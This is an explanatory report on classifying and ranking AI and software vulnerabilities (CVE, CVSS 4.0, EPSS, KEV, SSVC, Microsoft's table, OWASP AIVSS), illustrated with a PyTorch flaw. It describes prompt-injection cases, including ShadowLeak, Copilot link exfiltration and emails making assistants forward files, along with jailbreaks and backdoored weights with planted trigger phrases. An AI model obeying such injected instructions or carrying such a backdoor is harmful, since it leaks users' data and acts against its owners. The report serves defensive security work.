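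Alhajjar and colleagues also call for clear criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and bringing them into existing vulnerability management. Their 31 classes are types of weakness, so they could not become 31 CVEs. They are closer to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of kinds of flaw that CVE records cite. The GitLab and Amazon records both cite CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, which was submitted in June 2024, according to CIRCL's history of the entry. Sinha and colleagues propose the same division for unpatchable AI vulnerabilities. They would catalogue each general weakness as a class, as CWE does, and each specific implementation as a vulnerability, as the CVE list does.

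### Whether AI flaws belong in the existing catalogue

Few people dispute that errors in the software around a model should get CVEs. People disagree about whether flaws in the model itself should, and about findings that involve harm but no break-in.

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the AI chip and software maker NVIDIA, argues against assigning CVEs to models. It compares attacks on a model with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed the commands on. On this view, a model that answers a hostile prompt is also working as designed, and the application should have controlled access or filtered the query. NVIDIA would also consider whether an identifier helps users find and fix something in one particular model. If the same attack works on all models,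 a CVE only repeats that fact. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model with a planted backdoor, because the poisoned file is a distinct object that users can look for and delete. The CVE rules also permit an identifier for products that someone has modified to be malicious.

The point about usefulness is strong, but the comparison with SQL injection is weaker. Programmers can reliably separate database commands from a user's text, but they have no reliable way to do the same for a language model's input, so an application developer cannot remove the cause. NVIDIA's view that CVEs exist for "discrete, fixable weaknesses" is also narrower than the CVE rules, which allow a CVE even when no fix exists.

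The programme's working group leans towards NVIDIA's position. The CVE Board, which governs the programme, discussed the group's draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive identifiers, according to minutes from October 2025 (CVE Board, 2025). The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The Board had not yet decided whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post.

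One argument for using the existing system for AI flaws is that attackers take the easiest route in, whether through the model or the code, as Sinha and colleagues point out in writing about red teams. Another is that security institutions have spent decades developing disclosure procedures, and extending these would be quicker and cheaper than building new ones. The security company Palo Alto Networks, in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, also wants standards for AI vulnerabilities to become part of the CVE Program. Dumbris (2026), in *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers*, reports that in April the Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation became the first organisation authorised to issue CVEs specifically for AI infrastructure, including servers that use the Model Context Protocol. This makes it easier to get a CVE for the software that connects models to tools, but does not settle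 how to handle flaws in the models themselves.

The best argument for separate reports and databases is that a CVE record doesn't suit many model failures. It requires an affected product and a type of weakness, but no measure of how often the failure occurs. It also covers only cybersecurity, whereas a chatbot that encourages self-harm can injure someone without a security breach. According to Sinha and colleagues, who oppose this view, its supporters want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties (schemes that pay researchers for reports) with rules suited to AI. These supporters fear that fitting AI into established cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly.

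AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is one attempt at a better shape. It sorts reports by the strength of their evidence:

| Report type | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative judgement from one sample or a handful |
| Advisory | A qualitative judgement from several incidents |
| Measurement | A quantitative result with its data and metric |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical |

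A tester could file Inception in AVID as an issue after one success, then replace that report with a measurement after a thousand attempts on each service. A CVE record has no standard way to show that difference. So far, though, AVID overlaps with the CVE catalogue it might supplement. The first two reports on its 2026 list restate existing CVEs, and at the time of that release AVID was publishing reports but no new vulnerability records.

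The two systems can coexist, and each does something the other cannot. Deadlines and scanners depend on CVEs, so a flaw in a named product should have one if users need to act on it. A failure rate that varies between models is better recorded as a measurement, with a link to any related CVE. Including a doubtful case also does less harm than the word "vulnerability" suggests. At a forum in July 2026, according to notes by the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable pointed out that a CVE establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether to deal with it first. Under the programme's rules, an issuing organisation that cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign the identifier. However, participants at the forum were already struggling with volume, and they reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

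### NIST's change to the National Vulnerability Database

CVE records have also been less useful since April 2026, when NIST stopped trying to add details to every one. Submissions in the first three months of the year were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST had been unable to clear a backlog that began in early 2024, so it moved the waiting records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the issuing organisation has supplied one, and it re-examines an altered record only if it knows the change materially affects its analysis.

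NIST accepts that its priorities may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities. Users can email it to request analysis of a particular CVE, which it schedules as resources allow. An open-source agent toolkit that no federal agency uses may well fall outside the priority groups. Its CVE could then lack NIST's machine-readable product list, and a scanner that relies on the list would not warn a company running the toolkit. Suppliers can provide this information themselves, as Amazon did by stating the affected versions of its agent tools. A company that depends on smaller AI projects should follow their security advisories directly.

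### Disclosure when one flaw affects many developers

The usual path of disclosure has one researcher, one supplier and one patch. The Inception case had at least seven developers to inform. CERT/CC's dates show how much notice each had before publication on 25 April 2025:

| Developer | CERT/CC notified it on | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 |
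| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X | 8 April | 17 |

CERT/CC's note lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected service but does not list Microsoft among the notified suppliers. The note includes a statement from only one supplier, DeepSeek, although CERT/CC wrote that various suppliers had provided statements. The case suggests that finding the right contacts takes time, and that a coordinator who sets one publication date for everyone may give the last supplier notified a third as much notice as the first.

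The CVE Program sets no disclosure policy or minimum notice period. An issuing organisation that is not the supplier should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier. If a supplier that issues its own CVEs finds a flaw in another maker's component, and that maker also issues CVEs, the supplier must notify the maker and let it decide first. The maker of an assistant could therefore have to go to the model's developer. If a flaw is already public and the responsible organisation declines or fails to respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another organisation to assign a CVE identifier.

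Companies that have built products on a model are among those who need to know about model-level flaws, because they may be able to restrict the model's tools before the developer can retrain it. If anyone can download the model, nobody can list all the people who need to know. Sinha and colleagues note that the developer of such a model cannot mitigate a vulnerability after release, and suggest that unpatchable flaws may need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties.

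A longer period before disclosure makes sense while developers are working on a mitigation that will reach most users. It is harder to justify once they have done what they can. The Inception attack needed only a few sentences of fiction, which someone else might easily think of. Companies running downloaded copies of a model cannot add defences against an attack they have not heard about. A coordinator could warn those companies early and keep the exact prompts private for longer.

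### Findings in a company's own system

Organisations that issue CVEs should not assign them to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. An assistant that a company builds only for its own staff will therefore get none, so the company has to apply its own definition of a vulnerability. For each finding, the team can ask what an attacker from its threat model would gain, and whether the system's owner has accepted the resulting harm.

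| Finding | Vulnerability? | CVE? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant invents a holiday allowance | No, since no attacker gains anything | No |
| An employee coaxes it into writing an insulting poem | Usually not in an internal tool; perhaps if it writes to customers | Unlikely |
| Hidden text in an email makes it forward a salary file | Yes | No, because the assistant is private |
| A library runs code hidden in a model file | Yes | Yes, for the library |
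| Downloaded weights approve any invoice containing a planted phrase | Yes | Possibly, as a product someone has made malicious |

The salary leak may be the most urgent finding in the table. The company should give it an internal identifier and record it in the same register as the CVEs. Otherwise, reports that count only CVEs will omit it.

The team also needs to decide how many entries to make. Testers can easily produce fifty differently worded emails that all lead the assistant to forward files. The team can use the test in the CVE rules, which count problems separately if each can be fixed independently. Blocking outside addresses in the email tool would stop all fifty emails, so they can share one entry, with the emails kept as test cases. If another email gets the assistant to delete files, it needs a separate entry, because the block would not prevent that.

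## Ranking flaws in conventional software

Most parts of an AI system are ordinary software, and a team can rank their flaws with the same methods as any other IT department. CVE-2025-32434, for example, is a flaw in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks. The `torch.load` function reads a saved model from a file. Because these files can contain program code as well as numbers, PyTorch offers a setting, `weights_only=True`, that is meant to keep the code from running. The advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* credits Ji'an Zhou with showing that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on, although PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe. Version 2.6.0 fixes the problem, so the flaw is conventional even though the attack arrives in a model file.

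Four instruments are in common use for ranking such flaws:

| Instrument | Input | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | Eleven facts about the flaw, plus optional ones about attackers and the owner's systems | Expert-made lookup table with small adjustments | Severity from 0 to 10 |
| EPSS | Published exploit code and other data about each CVE | Statistical model of past attacks | Probability of exploitation within 30 days |
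| KEV | Evidence of real attacks | Decision by CISA | Listed or not listed |
| SSVC | A few multiple-choice answers | Decision table | An action or a deadline |

### CVSS version 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the official specification, divides its metrics into four groups. The Base group describes the flaw itself, whoever owns the affected system. Five of its eleven metrics cover how hard the flaw is to exploit:

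- Attack Vector: over a network, from a neighbouring network, locally, or by physical contact
- Attack Complexity: whether the attacker must get round a built-in defence
- Attack Requirements: whether the attack depends on conditions such as timing
- Privileges Required: what access the attacker needs beforehand
- User Interaction: whether another person must take part, passively or actively

The other six cover harm. Three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system as high, low or none. The other three do the same for any other systems the attack affects.

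The scorer writes the answers as a line of abbreviations called a vector. GCVE (2025) reproduces the one that GitHub, which issued the CVE, gave the PyTorch flaw. Its first five entries cover how hard the flaw is to exploit:

`AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N`

This means that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without bypassing defences, relying on special conditions, having an account or getting help from a user. The other six entries, `VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`, record high harm of all three kinds in the vulnerable system and none in other systems.

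The Threat group has a single metric, Exploit Maturity, which records whether attacks have occurred, only proof-of-concept code exists, or neither is known. The Environmental group lets an owner replace any Base answer with one that fits its systems. The owner can also state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter there. The Supplemental group adds information, such as whether an attack could injure someone, but never changes the score.

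The first three groups allow about 15 million different vectors. The CVSS maintainers sorted these into 270 sets of comparable severity and asked experts to compare the sets. They used the answers to put the sets in order, then asked experts where the boundaries between bands such as "high" and "critical" should fall. Finally, they spread the sets in each band over the scores available there. The calculation for a new vector has four steps:

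1. Find the vector's set by checking its metrics in small groups. For example, a flaw reaches the top level of the first group only if the attack works over a network and needs neither privileges nor user interaction.
2. Look up the set's score, *S*, which is the score of the most severe vector in the set.
3. For each group *i*, find the score *Sᵢ* of the set one level down. Count the single-step changes, *dᵢ*, that separate the vector from the top of its own set, and divide by the largest number possible in that set, *Dᵢ*.
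4. Subtract the average of these adjustments and round to one decimal place.

*score = S − (1/n) × Σ (S − Sᵢ) × dᵢ/Dᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of groups that have a lower level to compare with. The PyTorch flaw is at the top in every group except harm to other systems, where it is at the lowest level, so that group is not counted. The formula therefore subtracts nothing, and the flaw gets its set's full score of 9.3, which is in the critical band (9.0 to 10.0).

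That 9.3 is a Base score, which rests on pessimistic assumptions. If nobody fills in Exploit Maturity, the formula assumes that attacks have occurred, although FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* puts the share of CVEs with known exploits at only 3% to 5%. The guide shows how an owner can correct the score, using a network device whose vector happens to be identical to PyTorch's. Each row keeps the changes above it:

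| What the owner knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the Base metrics | 9.3 |
| The device is behind a firewall | 8.7 |
| An intrusion prevention system recognises the attack | 7.7 |
| The device runs only at certain times | 7.7 |
| Only administrators can reach it | 7.3 |
| Proof-of-concept code exists, but no known attacks | 6.4 |

The limited running times don't lower the score because the formula puts Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements in one group with only two levels, and the intrusion prevention system has already moved the device to the lower level.

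An owner could enter the same corrections for PyTorch and get the same numbers, but some of them would be wrong. A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop an employee from downloading a malicious model and loading it. The maintainers recommend confirming that a control works before changing a metric. For a flaw like this one, the team should check the control against the route the file would take.

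### The dispute over the formula

The article *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* argues that the formula lacks justification, the specification is inconsistent, and the scores do not correlate with real-world exploitation. The first objection was easy to support for version 3, which calculated scores with an equation. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the specification never explained why an attack from a neighbouring network has a value of 0.62, or why the equation raises one term to the 15th power.

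They also describe where the equation came from. The maintainers labelled a set of real vulnerabilities by severity and hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the labels. The fit was imperfect, and the specification allowed scores to deviate from the intended band by up to 0.5 points. The specification did not include the data outsiders would have needed to check the fit.

Mell and colleagues, who included members of the maintaining group, therefore ran a test that others could repeat. They took the 66 vectors that covered 90% of the vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database. Twelve experts from the group compared vectors two at a time, judging which was more severe and whether by a little or a lot. A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings, and the researchers then looked for scores that fitted the merged ranking and were as close as possible to the official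 ones. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. All but one of the 66 vectors were in the right band. Mell and colleagues concluded that people could use the equation without understanding how it works.

The test is a good answer to the charge that the numbers are arbitrary, because it shows that the equation reproduces the opinions of the people who maintain it. But it doesn't show that those opinions match the harm that attacks cause, and it didn't include any data on exploitation. Version 4.0 has since replaced the equation with the lookup table, which still depends on expert judgement but makes its role easier to see.

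Other critics object more to how people use the scores. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, think too many organisations use Base scores to decide how much risk they face. Manion also belonged to the group that maintains CVSS. In the mailing-list discussion *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Bruce (2019), a member of Intel's product security team, replied that using Base scores this way was a basic mistake in vulnerability management, not a problem with CVSS.

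The maintainers of CVSS agree that treating the Base score as a measure of risk is a mistake. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". But suppliers and public databases typically publish only the Base score, since they cannot know each customer's systems. A company that lacks an accurate inventory of its equipment cannot fill in the other metrics, so it tends to use the Base score alone.

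### EPSS

EPSS gives each CVE a probability of exploitation within 30 days and a percentile that ranks it against other CVEs. In an example from GitHub (2024), a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means that exploitation is very likely and that 95% of other vulnerabilities are less likely to be exploited.

The first version of EPSS used just 16 variables so that it would work in a spreadsheet, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Version 5, the current one, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes a model that ranks CVEs by how likely attackers are to exploit them. Its inputs include published exploit code, which a separate program finds and classifies. A calibration step then turns the ranking into probabilities. If the calibration is good, attackers will exploit about 10 of every 100 CVEs that score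 10%.

GCVE shows an EPSS score of 0.43% for the PyTorch flaw on 6 June 2026, which is higher than the scores of 63% of all CVEs. If that monthly probability stayed constant and each month were independent, the chance of exploitation over a year would be about 5%, but scores change. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records a fall from 1.22% to 0.43% on 27 May, although the CVE record had not changed since December. These figures predate version 5, so a team should look up the current score before using it.

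EPSS doesn't account for a particular company's circumstances. A low score means that attacks anywhere are unlikely, but a company whose threat model includes a state agency might still be the target of a rare attack. EPSS also doesn't measure harm. A flaw that reveals a software version number and scores 20% may matter less than one that exposes every customer record and scores 1%.

Published exploit code has also become less reliable evidence. In the Help Net Security interview, Dewhurst said that people ask an AI model to write an exploit from the few details available, then post code that looks convincing but doesn't work. This can happen dozens of times for one vulnerability. He considers talk of such code the most over-trusted sign of danger, and ranks it below incident reports, attacks on decoy systems and internet-wide scanning. A team that believes a fake exploit may also choose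 "proof-of-concept" for Exploit Maturity in CVSS when "unreported" would be correct. Empirical Security says that version 5 is better at identifying code that may indicate a raised risk, but gives no separate figures for this.

### The KEV catalogue

CISA's catalogue lists only vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, so a listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous. The catalogue contains no scores or predictions.

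The absence of a listing is much weaker evidence of safety. Dewhurst says his firm, KEVIntel, has recorded more than a thousand exploited CVEs that are missing from CISA's catalogue. The firm places real applications and devices on the internet as decoys, uses AI to sort the attacks they receive, and has a researcher try to reproduce each new one in a laboratory. It also accepts some reports from suppliers and other researchers. KEVIntel has an interest in showing that the official list is incomplete, but it offers a plausible explanation for the gap, which is that CISA is a large organisation that can be slow and focuses on what federal agencies use.

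The PyTorch flaw was not in the catalogue in May 2026, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025).

### SSVC

CERT/CC developed SSVC to try to improve on CVSS and released the first version in 2019. The user answers a few questions, called decision points, and finds the matching row of a table. The row gives an action, so the user doesn't need to calculate a score first. Organisations can use different decision points and tables, since a supplier writing patches has different choices to make from a hospital installing them.

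In CISA's table for BOD 26-04, the directive's four questions are the decision points. Each has two answers, which makes 16 rows, and each row leads to a deadline. KEV status and public exposure are fairly simple to check, but the other two need exact definitions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* provides:

| Decision point | Answer | Definition |
|---|---|---|
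| Automatable | Yes | Attackers "can reliably automate steps 1-4 of the kill chain" |
| Automatable | No | They cannot reliably automate those steps |
| Technical Impact | Total | The exploit gives "total control over the behavior of the software", or total disclosure of all information on the system |
| Technical Impact | Partial | The exploit gives limited control or information exposure, or "an importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control" |

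The kill chain is a standard description of the stages of an attack. The first four stages are reconnaissance (finding targets), weaponisation (preparing the attack), delivery (getting it to the target) and exploitation. An attacker who can automate all four can attack thousands of machines with little more effort than it takes to attack one. An attack normally doesn't count as automatable if a person must research each victim and write a convincing email.

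The last clause in the definition of "partial" covers attacks that depend on luck. Suppose an exploit takes over a program only if the attacker correctly guesses where something is stored in memory, and a wrong guess crashes the program. If one guess in a million is right, an analyst could rate the impact as partial, even though a successful attack gives total control. The definition does not set a threshold for "importantly low", and the odds per attempt would not be enough on their own, because the risk also depends on how quickly the attacker can retry. One chance in a thousand is small if each failure takes the program offline for an hour, but an attacker who can retry every second will probably succeed within the first hour.

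CVSS explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attack needs from Attack Complexity. An attack that works only when the timing is right counts under Attack Requirements instead, and the harm metrics still describe a successful attack. The same unreliable exploit can therefore have a "high" impact in CVSS and a "partial" one in SSVC.

CISA answered its SSVC questions about the PyTorch flaw 18 minutes after the CVE record was published, while NIST's severity score took 40 days. This speed matters when attackers may need only a day. CISA recorded no known exploitation, "yes" for Automatable and "total" for Technical Impact. The exploitation answer describes the position in April 2025 and may now be out of date.

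### How far scorers disagree

In the test of the version 3 equation, the twelve experts compared pairs of finished vectors and only had to decide which was worse. Even so, two experts disagreed on an average of 22.5% of pairs and ranked the vectors in opposite orders on 14.4%. One expert repeated the test and contradicted their own earlier answers on 27.9% of pairs. The voting procedure reduced the effect of many of these differences, but a company usually relies on one analyst's judgement.

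People who score real flaws must also choose the vector, so their scores have more chances to differ. When 59 evaluators rescored vulnerabilities they had scored in an earlier study, 68% gave a different severity rating.

The PyTorch flaw shows how scorers can reasonably disagree. GitHub scored it as needing no user interaction. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) scores it as needing active user interaction, because the attacker has to trick somebody into loading the file. With the other Base metrics unchanged, this lowers the score from 9.3 (critical) to 8.6 (high). GitHub's choice fits a website that automatically loads any model a visitor uploads, while Cybersecurity Help's fits a researcher who downloads a model and opens it. Base scores are supposed to assume a reasonable worst case, which favours GitHub, but most users of a library cannot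 tell from the score which case the scorer assumed.

Some disagreements are probably just errors. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434 torch* gives a version 3.1 vector with high attack complexity and only a low loss of integrity, for a Base score of 3.7. NIST's version 3.1 score for the same flaw is 9.8. The Fluid Attacks entry also gives a version 4.0 vector identical to GitHub's. A second entry for the same flaw, Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434 pytorch* (2025), reverses the pattern, with a severe version 3.1 vector and a mild version 4.0 one. Both entries are labelled "critical". A tool that read only the first entry's version 3.1 vector would rank the flaw near the bottom of the list.

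Suppliers may also have a motive to choose a lower score. Dewhurst has seen some suppliers claim that an attack requires a login when anonymous users could carry it out. If GitHub had changed only that answer in the PyTorch vector, the score would have fallen from 9.3 to 8.7, again below the critical band. NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the supplier has provided one, so fewer such mistakes will be checked independently. Analysts can at least read the vector along with the score to see which answer to question.

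### How much work each rule saves

Two measures help compare rules for choosing which vulnerabilities to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that a rule flags, and efficiency is the share of flagged vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 CVEs, and attackers exploit 40 of them in the next month. A rule that flags 100, including 30 of those 40, has a coverage of 75% and an efficiency of 30%. A team can raise coverage by flagging more vulnerabilities, but efficiency usually falls.

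A common rule is to fix everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher. Empirical Security calculates that this flags more than half of all published CVEs. In the example, that would be over 500 flaws, so the rule's efficiency would be below 8% even if it caught all 40 exploited ones. The figure of 40 is realistic, since *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month, just under 4% of the CVEs that EPSS now covers. The rule's coverage can also look better than it is, because choosing half the CVEs at random would catch about half of the exploited ones.

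These figures show that a high CVSS score is a poor guide to exploitation, though they don't rule out some correlation. They also concern use of the Base score alone, which the maintainers advise against. An owner who adds threat information to the Base score can flag far fewer flaws. FIRST's implementation guide reports large savings from such adjustments but gives no percentages.

Empirical Security tested versions 4 and 5 of EPSS on the same data from 4 May 2026. The test measured how well each version ranked exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, which is 23% higher. The test was not independent, because Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells support for it.

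The announcement claims that EPSS can match or exceed the coverage of a severity rule with much less work, but it gives no coverage or efficiency figures for version 5 at any threshold. Its measure summarises the whole ranking, so a team cannot work out from 0.633 how many exploited flaws it would miss by ignoring flaws scored below 10%. To find out, the team could take the EPSS scores for its own software from a past date and count how many of the flaws that attackers later exploited were below 10%.

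Every flaw in the KEV catalogue has been exploited, so a rule based on the catalogue wastes little effort on flaws that attackers have never used. But KEVIntel's additions suggest that the catalogue misses some exploited flaws, and it cannot flag a flaw before the first known attack. With SSVC, the work saved depends on the owner's equipment as well as the CVEs. A company with few publicly exposed machines can defer many more flaws than one that runs hundreds of websites.

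### Four rankings of the PyTorch flaw

Suppose a company uses the vulnerable version of PyTorch in two places. A public service loads models customers upload, and an internal server loads only models the company trained itself. The results below use the scores from spring 2026 and an example EPSS threshold of 10%.

| Rule | Public service | Internal server |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS Base score of 9.0 or more | Urgent | Urgent |
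| EPSS of 10% or more | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Listed in KEV | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| SSVC table for BOD 26-04 | Fix within 3 days | Fix within 60 days |

The first three rules give the same result for both machines because they use only facts about the flaw. CVSS and EPSS do not contradict each other, since a flaw can be very harmful and still unlikely to be attacked this month. The SSVC table gives the two machines different results because it includes exposure. Its result is the most sensible of the four, since anyone with an account on the public service could upload a malicious file, while an attacker would first have to get into the company to plant one on the internal server.

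The table works less well for a researcher's laptop that loads models from a public website. CERT/CC defines a publicly exposed asset as one that untrusted people can reach over a public network. Nobody can connect to the laptop from outside, so it counts as unexposed and its deadline is 60 days, the same as the internal server's. But a stranger can publish a malicious model and wait for the researcher to download it. A team that has identified this route in its threat model should upgrade PyTorch on the laptop well before the deadline.

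## Ranking flaws in models and agents

The PyTorch flaw works in much the same way every time someone loads a malicious file into an affected version. Prompt injection is less predictable. If a stranger's email sometimes makes the company assistant forward a salary file, the team can give the flaw a CVSS score, but the score won't measure how often the attack works, and it may be wrong as soon as somebody connects a new tool to the assistant.

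### What conventional scores leave out

CVSS does not measure how many attempts an attack needs, so an injection that works nine times in ten gets the same score as one that works once in a thousand.

Harm also depends on what the model can reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. The attack needed access to both the inbox and the web. A supplier's single CVSS score cannot reflect what each customer has connected to the agent.

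CVSS 3.1 has no direct way to represent an attack that runs up the system owner's computing bill or traps an agent in a loop. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) used it to score attacks on language-model systems and had to approximate, and quite different attacks ended up with similar values for how easy they were to exploit.

Scorers also disagree about whether a jailbreak harms a system. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, rates a jailbreak as a high loss of integrity because the attacker can make the model behave as they wish. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, holds that a model that produces hateful language on demand damages the company's reputation but leaves confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. They disagree about whether "integrity" covers a model's behaviour as well as its data. A team should settle this before it starts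 scoring, or two analysts could put the same jailbreak at opposite ends of the list. Even then, the scores may not help to rank jailbreaks against each other, since most of those in *LLM in the Middle* received the same severity.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an attack works with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. It fails *m* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, provided the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

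*P = 1 − (1 − p)^m*

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of succeeding and the attacker makes *m* = 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
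| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter more than the success rate. An injection that works once in a thousand emails has a 63% chance of working at least once if a stranger can send it to 1,000 employees. An attack that works 20% of the time but requires a login that the system locks after three failures has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). If both would do equal harm, a team that compared only success rates would rank them in the wrong order.

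Attempts are not always independent. Suppose an attack always works against one configuration in a thousand and never against the others. Repeating it against the same company gives the same result every time, but sending it to 1,000 companies with independently chosen configurations gives the same 63% chance of at least one success. A team should therefore find out whether failures are random or caused by something fixed in its own system.

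Detection also lowers the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the owner notices one in a hundred failed attempts and immediately and permanently blocks the attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 9%. This depends on the attacker being unable to return under another name, a strong assumption for email.

Testing gives only limited reassurance about rare failures. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes is useful evidence only if it involves many more attempts than the attacker is likely to make.

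### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft has published criteria for ranking AI flaws since at least 2019, when Marshall, Parikh and colleagues wrote a supplement to its criteria for ordinary software. They grouped deliberate attacks by technique, such as data poisoning and model stealing. Microsoft still names techniques in its current table, but bases severity on what the attacker achieves or how confidential the exposed data is. It rates each flaw as critical, important, moderate or low.

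| Flaw | Circumstances | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, or an input altered to mislead the model | Steals another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user, with no click | Critical |
| The same | The same, but the user must click at least once | Important |
| Model theft through queries | Weights or architecture are confidential / general / public | Critical / important / low |
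| Reconstructing training records, or inferring sensitive details in them | Training data is confidential / general / public | Important / moderate / low |
| Inferring whether a record was in the training data, or sensitive properties of the whole dataset | Training data is confidential / anything less | Moderate / low |
| Extracting another user's input | Input is confidential / anything less | Important / low |
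| Extracting the system prompt | Any | Not a vulnerability |
| Harmful content | Depends on context | In or out of scope, with no severity rating |

The model-theft row covers copying a model by querying it. If an attacker instead downloads the weights from a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft uses its ordinary criteria for information disclosure. Copying a public model scores low because the attacker gains almost nothing.

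Extracting the system prompt does not count as a vulnerability, so owners should keep passwords out of it and assume that users can read it.

The table rates a flaw by its result, so it already accounts for a system's permissions. A prompt injection that makes an assistant email a colleague's files to a stranger is critical. The same text does not qualify for either of the top two ratings if the assistant cannot reach other people's data or act for them. A rating therefore applies to a flaw in one product, and the owner should reconsider it when the product gains a tool.

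The distinction based on clicks is less convincing. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. An email containing injected instructions made Copilot fetch data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user had to click for the data to leak. This fits the "important" row. But if an attacker reaches 100 inboxes and each recipient has a 2% chance of clicking, the chance that somebody clicks is 87%. Requiring a click greatly reduces the number of victims, but it may do little to protect a company that a single leak would badly harm.

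The table has no column for success rate. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but does not give a number. Attacks that infer training data count only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", but Microsoft sets no threshold. Two Microsoft analysts could therefore disagree about how to rate an unreliable attack even if they agreed about the harm.

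Microsoft lists 11 categories of harmful content, including hate speech, self-harm and information about chemical or biological weapons. It decides whether to investigate based on the depth of the answer, how available the information already is and how the user obtained it. The table does not show whether a weapons jailbreak should take priority over a data leak.

### OWASP's scores for agents

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores flaws from 0 to 10. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it was still the current version in mid-2026, according to Spektion's *AI Security*. The method starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. In OWASP's example, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database is dangerous in a passive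 reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The scorer rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in low-risk areas | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only, or no outside access | Some writing, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools |
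| Language | Accepts only structured input | Ordinary language for questions and search | Ordinary language directs plans and tools |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation with strict controls | High variation with weak controls |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Incomplete logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
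| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of account | Can take on other roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Part of a complex group |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or generate and run code |

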